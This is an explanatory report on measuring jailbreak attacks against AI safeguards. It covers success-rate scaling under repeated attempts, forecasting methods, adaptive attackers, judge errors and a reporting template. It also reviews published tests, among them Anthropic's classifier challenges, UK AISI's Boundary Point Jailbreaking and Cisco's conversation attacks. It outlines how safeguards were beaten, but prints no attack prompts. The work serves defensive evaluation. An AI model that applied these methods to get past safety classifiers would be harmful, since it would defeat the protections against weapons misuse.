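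Real success rates usually climb more slowly than this formula predicts, because some requests are much less likely to succeed than others. Take 100 requests with an average chance of 0.1% per try. If each has that chance, ASR@1000 is 63%. If one has a 10% chance and the other 99 have none, ASR@1000 is 1%. A test with one try per request can't distinguish these cases. As long as tries are independent, ASR@N is never higher with uneven chances than with equal chances of the same average.

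Some requests seem almost never to succeed, even after many attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a test on a Llama model with a defence called SAGE, in which Best-of-N's success rate rose from 0% on one try to only 3% after 100. A different attack on the same defended model rose from 4.7% to 67%. To fit its results, the paper had to assume that a share of requests has no chance of success. That may be right, but 100 failures in a row are almost as likely when the true chance is one in 10,000 as when it is zero.

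Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that success rates grew in a fairly regular way despite this unevenness. They sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 159 harmful requests to models that were then leading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form. With altered versions, the attack broke 41% of them within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. The results roughly followed a power law:

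−log(ASR@N) = a × N⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. The two Sonnet figures imply that b is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in tries roughly halves −log(ASR). On the same curve, ASR@1000 is about 62%.

When attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail on any one request falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across requests falls much more slowly, following a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the difference to averaging over requests with very unequal odds of success. Attempts on the easy requests succeed early, and after that the average depends on increasingly hard ones.

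An attacker who breaks a request after 10,000 tries does not necessarily have a dependable jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues found that successful text prompts worked only about 30% of the time when sent again. ASR@B also allows a different prompt for every request, so a high value doesn't mean anyone has found a universal jailbreak. An evaluator who cares about universal jailbreaks should separately report how many requests the best single technique unblocked, and count the calls used to find it toward the total budget.

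### Forecasting from a small sample

Testing 159 requests 1,000 times each takes 159,000 calls. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method that estimates the result from about a tenth as many calls.

The evaluator sends each request n times and counts the successes. SABER assumes that each request has its own fixed chance of success per try, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set the shape of the curve, and the evaluator chooses the values that best explain the counts. For large N, the share of unbroken requests then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). Starting from the success rate already measured at n tries, the forecast is

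ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose an attack breaks 60% of requests within 100 tries each. If α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%. If α is 0.1, the forecast is about 68%. A larger α means fewer requests have a near-zero chance of being broken on any one try, so more of them are broken as the number of tries grows.

Feng and colleagues tested 12 combinations of attacker, model and judge. SABER predicted ASR@1000 from 100 tries per request, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true one, was off by 12.04 points. It assumes that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed. For random variations against GPT-4.1-mini, scored by one of the judges, the true ASR@1000 was 92.6%. The simple method predicted 77.2% and SABER 89.4%.

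SABER can also estimate how many tries an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. For a 95% success rate on Llama-3.1-8B, it predicted that random variations would need 466 tries, and they needed 484. It predicted 382 tries for a trained attacker model, which needed 320. These errors are small enough for planning a test, but perhaps too large for setting a limit on customers' requests without a safety margin.

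Nine of SABER's 12 forecasts for 1,000 tries were too low. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) offers a possible reason, arguing that the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law because the exponent drifts upwards as the number of tries grows. A forecast with a fixed exponent would then understate the danger from an attacker who makes many tries. Biroli's forecasting model treats a request that never succeeded as one whose odds of success were too low to measure, and it extrapolated from 100 tries to 10,000. However, the experiments used small open-weight models, and most of them altered the model's internal inputs, which an outsider can't do.

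*Depth, Not Breadth* suggests the opposite, since a group of unbreakable requests would eventually flatten the curve. The dispute is about requests that never succeeded in a short test. A tenfold extrapolation, such as from 100 tries to 1,000, therefore deserves some trust, but a forecast for a million tries mostly reflects the choice of statistical model.

### When the attacker learns from each try

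All of these forecasts assume that the tries are independent, which is fair for Best-of-N but not for an adaptive attacker.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much this kind of learning helps an attacker. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios, mostly prompt injection and attempts to extract protected information. In one, a coding assistant must protect a previous user's password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker could read all its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defender started afresh each time.

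If only the first round counted, attackers succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By round 15 the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues published for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0%.)

Extra tries alone would have raised these rates somewhat. Across all three defenders, attackers succeeded in the first round of 0.32% of contests. Fifteen independent tries at that rate would produce a success at most 4.7% of the time, but the actual figure was 11.4%. The first-round rate is based on only three successes, however, so a controlled comparison is better evidence. On three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without that history also had 15 tries but won none of 36. With no successes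 from the second group to work with, SABER could not have predicted the first group's success rate.

When the defender could also remember the earlier rounds, the attackers' success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% in a separate set of contests. A report should therefore specify whether the attacker could open a new conversation for each attempt, as customers of most hosted models can.

Using several attackers also means making more attempts. Together, the three attacking models found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but over three times as many contests. An evaluator who runs ten attacks and reports the best should count the calls from all ten.

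### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Each of these counts depends on a judge, and the chance that the judge wrongly flags at least one answer grows with the number of tries. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but an automated judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers as harmful. If the judge's errors are independent, the probability of at least one flagged answer in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The measured ASR@100 would therefore be about 63%, although the true rate is zero.

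A judge's false positives distort results more when successes are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is truly harmful, a judge that catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about 11 answers in every 1,000, only one of which is a real success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in practice when it compared automated judges with human labels on 6,642 answers. It concluded that much of the reported success of Best-of-N in particular came from false alarms. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. This result understates how accurate the judges are overall, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right.

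Judges can also miss harmful answers. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four open-weight judges with the majority view of three people on 596 answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the success rate each judge would have reported for the same answers.

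| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier, trained for the task | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, given a short rubric | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, given the same rubric | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, given the same rubric | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The three general-purpose judges were also easy to mislead. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful answer reversed 57% to 100% of their correct verdicts, compared with 3.4% of the trained classifier's. But all three are small models, and Gao didn't tune the rubric, so a current leading model with careful instructions might do much better. An evaluator would still have to check that model's accuracy, because a model's name alone is a poor guide to how well it judges.

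Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. For the trained classifier, this lowers the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure. When recall is low, the evaluator also has to divide by recall. Both corrections are reliable only for answers similar to those used to measure the judge's precision and recall. Precision measured on single answers won't hold for ASR@100, since each extra try adds another chance of a false alarm. For a repeated attack, people should check the flagged answers at the attempt budget that the report uses.

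Hughes and colleagues read every answer that their judge flagged. Their attack stopped as soon as the judge flagged an answer. If a person later rejected the flag, they counted the attack on that request as a failure, even though the attacker had tries left. For some models this made the success rate appear to level off. The evaluator should let the attack resume after a rejected flag. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed, because checking only the flagged ones can't reveal successful attacks that the judge missed.

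### Graded answers and useful answers

Judging whether an attack succeeded requires deciding how much help is enough. Hughes and colleagues counted any relevant information as a success, even if incomplete. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labellers scored responses from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. In one of their experiments, He and colleagues counted only a score of 5. An attack that mostly draws out partial answers would look strong under the first two rules and weak under the third.

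A graded score can preserve some of this information. The StrongREJECT rubric scores each response from 0 to 1, based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the response was. In tests on GPT-5, He and colleagues used it alongside a yes-or-no judge. CodeAttack succeeded on slightly more requests than ReNeLLM (33% versus 31%) but had a lower average score (0.21 versus 0.29).

The exact wording of a scoring rule can change the number of successes counted, even when software applies the rule without error. In the *Adaptive Adversaries* contests, the main scoring check found 108 successes. A broader check, which also looked for protected text inside quotations and refusals, found 152 in the same transcripts. In some of the additional cases, the model repeated text that the attacker had supplied, which breaks the rule but reveals nothing new. The original 108 also included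 approvals of code that the attacker might already have repaired, and excluding those reduced the count to 97.

A convincing answer may also be wrong. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) tested usefulness by training models to refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then jailbreaking them and marking their work. It found that jailbreaks reduced the usefulness of the answers by up to 91%. An attack's success rate didn't predict the size of the loss. In one test PAIR and TAP got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

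Newer evidence suggests that providers shouldn't count on this loss to make jailbreaks less dangerous. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of biology questions, and found that the loss shrank as the models became more capable. Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost very little under nearly all of them. Performance still fell on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past the classifiers now in use, but Boundary Point Jailbreaking does, and it caused no meaningful loss. Evaluators therefore need to measure how useful the answers are for the specific model and jailbreak. They can do much of this without producing dangerous material, by asking harmless technical questions through the same jailbreak and comparing the answers with the model's normal ones. A specialist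 should then check the remaining harmful answers.

### What zero successes show

If n independent trials all fail, the rule of three puts the true success rate below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n trials fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero successes in 300 trials therefore suggest a rate below 1%. When n is small, it is better to use the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 45% for five trials.

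The evaluator should count each request as one trial, because tries at the same request tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose an attack makes 100 tries at each of 100 requests and always fails. The rule of three then gives an ASR@100 below 3% for requests of the same kind. Dividing 3 by all 10,000 tries would suggest an average chance of success below 0.03% per try, which could be far too optimistic if the attack would succeed easily on a few untested requests.

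Even a correct upper limit on the success rate applies only to the kind of attacker tested. Jain and colleagues used a slightly more cautious formula to calculate an upper limit of 9.6% for attackers without any history, who won none of 36 contests. Attackers who could see their history, and so learn from it, won 36% of contests on the same scenarios with the same number of tries.

The rule assumes that each trial is a random draw from the same pool, and an adaptive search breaks that assumption. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts keeps changing the pool, and one discovery can raise the success rate from zero to nearly 100%. Counting whole teams as trials doesn't help much. If five independent teams fail, the exact formula still gives an upper limit of 45% on the chance that a sixth team of the same kind would succeed, and it gives no limit for a team with a better method. Boundary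 Point Jailbreaking, for instance, beat a defence that human testers had fully broken only once in 3,700 hours. After a long search without success, an evaluator can fairly report who searched, for how long and with what information, but not an upper limit on what the next attacker will achieve.

A count of zero successes may also result from how success is scored. In one *Adaptive Adversaries* scenario, a compliance assistant had to keep a vendor assessment confidential. The main check found no successes against Opus in 15 contests, but the broader check found 11.

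### A reporting template

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many claims about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on comparing success rates that don't measure the same thing. Readers can notice this only if the evaluator describes how they measured each rate.

That description should include settings that seem unrelated to safety. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the jailbreak prompts fixed and changed only the system prompt, giving the model one of five personality types. One attack's success rate on an old Llama model rose from 2% to 58%, while another attack's rate on a newer model fell from 54% to as little as 2%. A provider whose API customers write their own system prompts should therefore test several system prompts and report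 each result separately.

Reports should also give results for each topic separately. In the *Adaptive Adversaries* contests, attackers' overall success rates against Opus and GPT-5.4 were too close to tell apart. But in a larger follow-up on the password scenario, attackers succeeded in 30 of 60 contests against Opus and 6 of 60 against GPT-5.4.

The template below uses the hosted model with a biology classifier and the funded team from the earlier threat model. The figures in the last column are invented. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, calculated over requests because tries at the same request aren't independent.

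| Entry | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Record of the frozen defence, each system prompt, and whether bans applied | Frozen on 4 May; one system prompt; test accounts exempt from bans |
| Attacker | Knowledge, feedback, and whether each try could build on earlier ones | Knew the design; saw blocks and policy labels; adapted freely in new conversations |
| Requests | Number, source and topics | 200 biology requests that specialists wrote for this test |
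| Budget | Target calls per request and in total, attacker-model calls, time and money | 500 per request, at most 100,000 in all; 40,000 attacker-model calls; six months; $500,000 |
| Success rate | ASR at several budgets, with intervals | ASR@1: 0 of 200. ASR@10: 2 of 200, or 1% (0.3–3.6%). ASR@500: 12 of 200, or 6% (3.5–10.2%) |
| Average target calls | ATC, with its budget | 482 at a budget of 500 |
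| Judge | Person, model or rubric, its version, and the score that counts as success | A classifier flagged answers and two biologists decided; 4 or 5 out of 5 counted |
| Judge error | Share of flags that people confirmed, and harm found among unflagged answers | Biologists confirmed flags on 12 of 20 requests; they found no harm in 300 random unflagged answers, so up to 1% of those answers could be harmful |
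| Usefulness | Share of successful answers that were correct and went beyond public sources | 9 of 12 |
| Reuse | Requests unblocked by the best single technique, and how often it worked again | 4 of 200; worked on 30% of repeats |
| Forecast | Method and assumptions, kept apart from measured results | None, because the attacker adapted |
| Harmless requests | Share that the service wrongly blocked | 14 of 1,000, or 1.4% |
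| Gaps | What the test left out | Languages other than English, images, and larger budgets |

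## What tests of deployed safeguards have found

Few published tests of commercial services report everything in that template, and their results can seem contradictory because they measured different things. The fullest public record is for Constitutional Classifiers, safety classifiers that Anthropic introduced in 2025. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what Claude may help with, and trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from those rules. For instance, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

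Anthropic reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time against one with the first generation of classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the share of harmless requests that Claude refused. Because a single technique could account for every remaining success, the 4.4% average doesn't show whether a universal jailbreak exists, so Anthropic asked people to look for one.

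### Two exercises with human attackers

Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a model guarded by an early version of the classifiers, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that drew out about as much detail as an unguarded model would give on most of the target questions.

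In February 2025 Anthropic challenged the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by classifiers. Entrants could see how a grader scored each answer against a fixed rubric. They spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats over seven days, according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026). On the first question, 339 people got past the classifiers. Four people got answers to all eight, and the challenge produced one fully universal jailbreak.

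Later accounts often merge the two exercises. In its 2026 summary, Anthropic attributes the universal jailbreak to a "bug bounty", and Davies and colleagues at one point cite the paper on the invited test as the source for the public challenge's 3,700 hours. Readers may need to check which exercise is meant when a source says the classifiers withstood thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak.

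The effort needed to break this defence could be put at 50 hours or at 3,700. The four people who finished the challenge spent an estimated 50 hours each on average, and none spent less than 33. That average understates the effort because it leaves out everyone who tried and failed, and because the challenge closed after a week, so a person who needed 200 hours could not have finished. The 3,700-hour total overstates it, since about 95% of those hours came from people who never finished. A skilled attacker's expected effort probably lies between the two.

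The grader's feedback helped the entrants, and a real attacker would not have it. Those who passed the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. The last question took at least three hours of active work even for entrants who had passed the previous seven, so a technique that works across a domain may still need adjusting for each new request.

Answers that got past the classifiers also seemed to lose some detail. The rubric gave points for specific facts that a version of the model without safeguards usually includes. Averaged over the eight questions, the entrants' passing answers scored 4.8 points and the unguarded model's scored 7.0. Anthropic treats this as evidence that jailbreaks weaken a model, but acknowledges that entrants moved on as soon as they passed and so had little reason to aim higher. On one question, the entrants' answers scored higher than the unguarded model's,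 4.8 to 4.4.

Neither exercise tested the classifiers that customers later used. Those were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they might have been easier to beat. Before releasing them in May 2025, Anthropic applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions to make about 10,000 prompts, and the new classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of prompts that had drawn out substantial detail during bug-bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for the older system. Both tests used fixed prompts that Anthropic already had. The bug bounty and other red-teaming found several methods that worked, and most, but not all, of these produced badly degraded answers.

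A low blocking rate can be misleading too. The same classifiers blocked only 64.6% of the questions in WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% of those in a test of practical virology. Both tests leave out the most dangerous questions, so an accurate classifier should let many of the remaining ones through. The classifiers blocked every question from Anthropic's own trial about planning a biological attack.

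### The second generation

Anthropic found that judging requests and answers together, as the second generation does, cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in human red-teaming but needed 50% more computing. In the system Anthropic described in early 2026, the probe that screens traffic first needs little computing and brought the total extra computing down to about 1%. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, this system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, 87% fewer than the original system.

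The rate of one refusal per 2,000 harmless requests is an average across all customers, most of whom never ask about pathogens, so the rate for biologists can be much higher. The first generation of classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests overall, but a classifier in one of Anthropic's 2025 experiments wrongly blocked 17.9% of a set of graduate-level biology questions. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude also blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A provider that wants to show its classifiers are usable should therefore report false refusals among biologists separately.

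In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the new system and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports this as 0.005 discoveries per thousand queries, the lowest rate of any approach it has tested. The rate depends heavily on how people used their attempts, since sending hundreds of near-identical prompts lowers it without revealing much about the defence.

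The absence of a universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours is weak evidence of progress. If the new system were no better than the old one, and people kept finding universal jailbreaks at the public challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would still find none in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time. The drop in successful attempts when one classifier read both sides of the conversation is stronger evidence because it came from a direct comparison.

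Anthropic also measured how jailbreaks affected the model's abilities. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 74% to as little as 32% (guessing would score 25%) under some of the techniques that had caused problems for the first generation. Other techniques lowered accuracy much less. Anthropic calls this variation concerning because it suggests attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

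### An automated attack with one-bit feedback

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports that its attack, BPJ, used one-bit feedback to produce universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's classifiers and the classifier that screened requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack to beat its classifiers, and that the result would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

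Both tests concerned biological misuse and were scored on questions that had not been used to develop the attack. A rubric listed specific technical details, and each answer's score is the share of those details it contained.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the version tested | 27 November 2025 | 6–7 November 2025 |
| Safeguard attacked | Constitutional Classifiers | Input classifier |
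| Queries used to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of those queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries, averaged over questions | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average score with basic further prompting | 68% | Not reported |
| Best score with basic further prompting | 80.4% | Not reported |

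The columns do not show which company had the better defence, because Anthropic supplied the questions for Claude, while UK AISI wrote a separate set designed to violate OpenAI's policies. According to Davies and colleagues, the averages for Claude also leave out empty responses. Counting those as zero would lower the averages. Once an attacker is past the classifier, a little extra prompting can recover much more dangerous detail. A tester who stopped at the plain attack on Claude would have reported that it recovered about a quarter of the dangerous detail, when extra prompting could recover two-thirds.

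The researchers used BPJ only against the classifiers. They got past the models' own refusals with a simple jailbreak that people had already found, and they describe this step as much easier than beating the classifiers.

UK AISI compares its result with the 3,700 hours of human attempts in the public challenge, but those entrants attacked early classifiers trained on chemical weapons. BPJ attacked the biology classifiers guarding Sonnet 4.5 nine months later. It is unclear whether the second generation of classifiers was in place by then, so BPJ's success may not contradict Anthropic's statement that no red-teamer has found a universal jailbreak in the newer system.

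BPJ needed 25,000 to 30,000 queries to beat a simple classifier that the researchers built by prompting GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. The deployed commercial systems took more than 20 times as many. A version of Best-of-N never beat even the simple classifier, which suggests that repeated attempts alone would have achieved little here and that BPJ depended on learning from its blocked requests.

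The figures of $330 and $210 cover only the queries. UK AISI spent months developing BPJ, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the Institute's help. The researchers withheld some details of the method and all the attack text. After watching experienced engineers try to rebuild the attack from the public paper, they concluded that rebuilding it against a real service would take substantial further work.

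The tests also ran on accounts exempt from bans. If half of the 660,000 requests to Claude had been blocked and the provider had closed each account after its hundredth block, the attack would have used up 3,300 accounts. Needing that many accounts would stop most individuals, but not necessarily an organised group like the reseller with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone can stop BPJ and recommends cross-request monitoring.

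UK AISI gave both companies at least six weeks' notice before publishing. Each company reproduced the attack and developed measures against it, so the scores apply to the services as they were in November 2025.

### How long experts need

UK AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. These jailbreaks extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards, which is less reassuring than the degraded answers in Anthropic's challenge.

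The time needed to jailbreak a model had grown, at least for the best defences. The report compares two unnamed leading models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unblocked requests about biological misuse on the earlier model. An expert working on the later model took more than seven hours and had to invent a new universal jailbreak. The Institute calls this a 40-fold increase.

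Those times cover making the models comply at a high rate, but not checking whether the answers were right or whether a novice could use them. The comparison also can't establish a general trend, because it had only one model in each condition, and UK AISI says that progress has been uneven. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up worked on some of the newest systems it tested. Even on a well-guarded model, requests outside biology were often much easier to unblock, and some malicious requests got an answer without any jailbreak.

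More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. Using results from a public attack contest, UK AISI found that models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences in robustness mainly to how much effort each company put into its safeguards.

The Institute's list of publications showed no second edition of the trends report by late October 2026, so its most recent trend figures on expert time cover models released up to October 2025. Applying the "seven hours" figure to a current service would require a new test.

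### What developers report about newer models

Developers' own documents are more current but give outsiders less information. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement in the model's own refusals, and the classifiers around the model might still catch requests it doesn't refuse. But OpenAI chose the tests, and a refusal rate can't be converted into the hours an expert would need to jailbreak the model.

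OpenAI's system card for Astra describes the model as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. OpenAI bases this claim on offline tests and on jailbreak testing by its staff and outsiders. It also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and launched new automated attacks.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI describes the arrangement as continuous rather than tied to a particular launch. This gives testers time to try again after each fix, which a short review before release would not.

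Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that, with safeguards on, the model scored about the same on cybersecurity tasks as Opus 4.8, its fallback model. Anthropic concludes that the classifiers are good at recognising cybersecurity work. But ordinary test tasks are not disguised, so this result measures the classifiers' coverage, not their resistance to jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic disputed the claim.

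### Cisco's tests of whole conversations

Cisco, a networking and security company, found much higher success rates on some models. Its May 2026 report, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), tested 15 commercial models through their APIs. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and the researchers also ran 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the replies. The table gives seven of the results, rounded to whole numbers.

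| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

GPT-5.4 resisted single-prompt attacks almost as well as Claude Opus 4.5, but in conversations, attacks succeeded against it more than twice as often as against Claude. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved the success rate of attacks in conversations.

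Conley and Chang attribute the gaps between the columns to letting the attacker adapt, but the two tests must also have used requests or methods of unequal difficulty. An attacker who can hold a conversation can always send the single prompt first, so on the same requests the second column should never be lower. It is much lower for all three of Amazon's Nova models. The difference in difficulty probably explains part of the other models' gaps as well.

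Attack success depended much more on the model than on the type of attack. Across five families of conversational attack, the average success rate ranged only from 20% to 30%. Within each family, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. Newer and larger models weren't always safer. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11% against Opus 4.5, and they succeeded about twice as often against the full-size GPT-5.4 as against its two smaller versions.

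The success rates are per attack, and each conversation contained nearly five attacks on average. If the successes were spread across many conversations, the share of conversations with at least one success could be considerably higher.

In July 2026 Constantin, relaying a Wall Street Journal story, wrote that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The headline added that attack success rates "hit 88%". That figure comes from the May report, where it is the success rate against Grok with reasoning off across many kinds of harm, so it doesn't measure how often attacks got information about biological weapons from the other three chatbots.

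### Why the results differ

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a UK AISI red-teamer says jailbreaking looks very easy on Twitter but can look very hard in companies' papers. The results of the tests above differ just as widely, mostly because the tests measured different things.

| Test | Type of harm | What the attackers faced | Effort | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | Chemical weapons | A model with early classifiers | 3,700 hours in all | A passing score on all eight questions |
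| BPJ, November 2025 | Biological misuse | Deployed classifiers, without bans | 660,000 or 800,000 queries | Technical details in answers to new questions |
| UK AISI's expert test, reported December 2025 | Biological misuse | An unnamed leading system | More than 7 hours | A high rate of compliance |
| Cisco's conversations, May 2026 | Mixed | 15 models through their APIs | About 466 attacks per model | A success label from Cisco's own process |
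| OpenAI's test of Astra, 2026 | Cybersecurity | The model's refusals | OpenAI's set of jailbreak tests | No refusal |

Much of the gap between Cisco and the others comes from the type of harm. Cisco's requests covered many subjects, including hate speech, profanity, branded content and murder. Success rates in conversations ranged from 4% for bomb threats to 61% for murder, although each figure is based on fewer than 80 attacks. Anthropic's classifiers target a few weapons-related subjects and would not be expected to block profanity. UK AISI suggests that subjects with few innocent uses are also easier to defend, because the provider can block more without annoying honest customers.

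The safeguards differed too. Conley and Chang say they measured the underlying models, not finished products with their own system prompts and content filters. A chatbot built on one of these models might do better than the model's score, or worse if the company wrote a careless system prompt.

The results also depend on how success is judged. Cisco's report reused success labels from an existing process and did not check them again. Conley and Chang warn against reading the rates as absolute measures of harm, and note that the team deliberately included prompts known to work well. In Anthropic's challenge, attackers had to obtain specific facts on eight questions in a row to succeed. The challenge recorded four successes, but would have recorded 339 if it had stopped after the first question.

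Cisco's five-turn result and Anthropic's red-teaming are therefore compatible. A user may be able to get some information about biological weapons from Claude in five messages, even though 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no technique that reliably gets it to answer most dangerous questions. Cisco's result matters more if a single answer is enough to cause harm. Anthropic's main threat model assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, but the company acknowledges some uncertainty about this and says its protection is weaker against someone who needs only a little help.

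### Novices, experts and automated attackers

None of these tests had a representative group of novices attack a current service. The public challenge comes closest, but its entrants chose to take part, received feedback from a grader and included some highly skilled people. Its results suggest that many people can get one forbidden answer past early classifiers but very few can keep doing so. UK AISI's experts took seven hours to develop a universal jailbreak, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer to develop a comparable one.

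A novice doesn't have to develop a jailbreak, though. The weakness that UK AISI's expert exploited in 10 minutes was already public, and some recent systems were still vulnerable to jailbreaks of that kind. How well safeguards stop novices therefore depends on whether a working jailbreak is circulating and whether another sufficiently capable model is less well guarded. Cisco's results suggest that such a model is easy to find for many subjects, but they don't establish this for biological weapons.

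Skilled people can still get past strong safeguards in hours or days. Providers offer rewards to encourage them to report what they find. Anthropic's bug bounty offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic calculates as $520 an hour for someone who needs 50 hours. That may attract honest researchers, but it is less likely to sway someone who wants the blocked answers for themselves or has a buyer who will pay more. Anthropic planned to monitor black markets for signs that its bounties were too low.

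The automated attack BPJ took months of expert work to create, then a few hundred dollars to run against each of two companies' classifiers. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to resist less skilled people with smaller budgets, so BPJ exceeded what they were meant to withstand. But such a program only has to be developed once, and AI agents can already write and improve attack programs with little human help. If the program leaked or someone rebuilt it, the remaining obstacle would be sending hundreds of thousands of requests without losing access. UK AISI used exempt accounts, so it did not test that obstacle.

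## Detecting and limiting repeated probing

UK AISI's attack needed hundreds of thousands of requests against each company, which leaves a lot of evidence. A provider whose classifier can't stop every prompt may still be able to make the search for a working jailbreak slow, expensive or easy to detect. Most ways of doing this also inconvenience honest customers, and most work much less well if an attacker can open new accounts cheaply.

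### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests an account may send in a given period. Limits that suit busy commercial customers are usually too generous to hinder an attacker's search. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that Google's image-recognition service then allowed each user 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, one account could complete a search of 300,000 requests in under three hours. A limit of 100 requests a day would stretch the search to more than eight years, but no company could run a product on such an account. An attacker with 100 accounts would still finish in a month.

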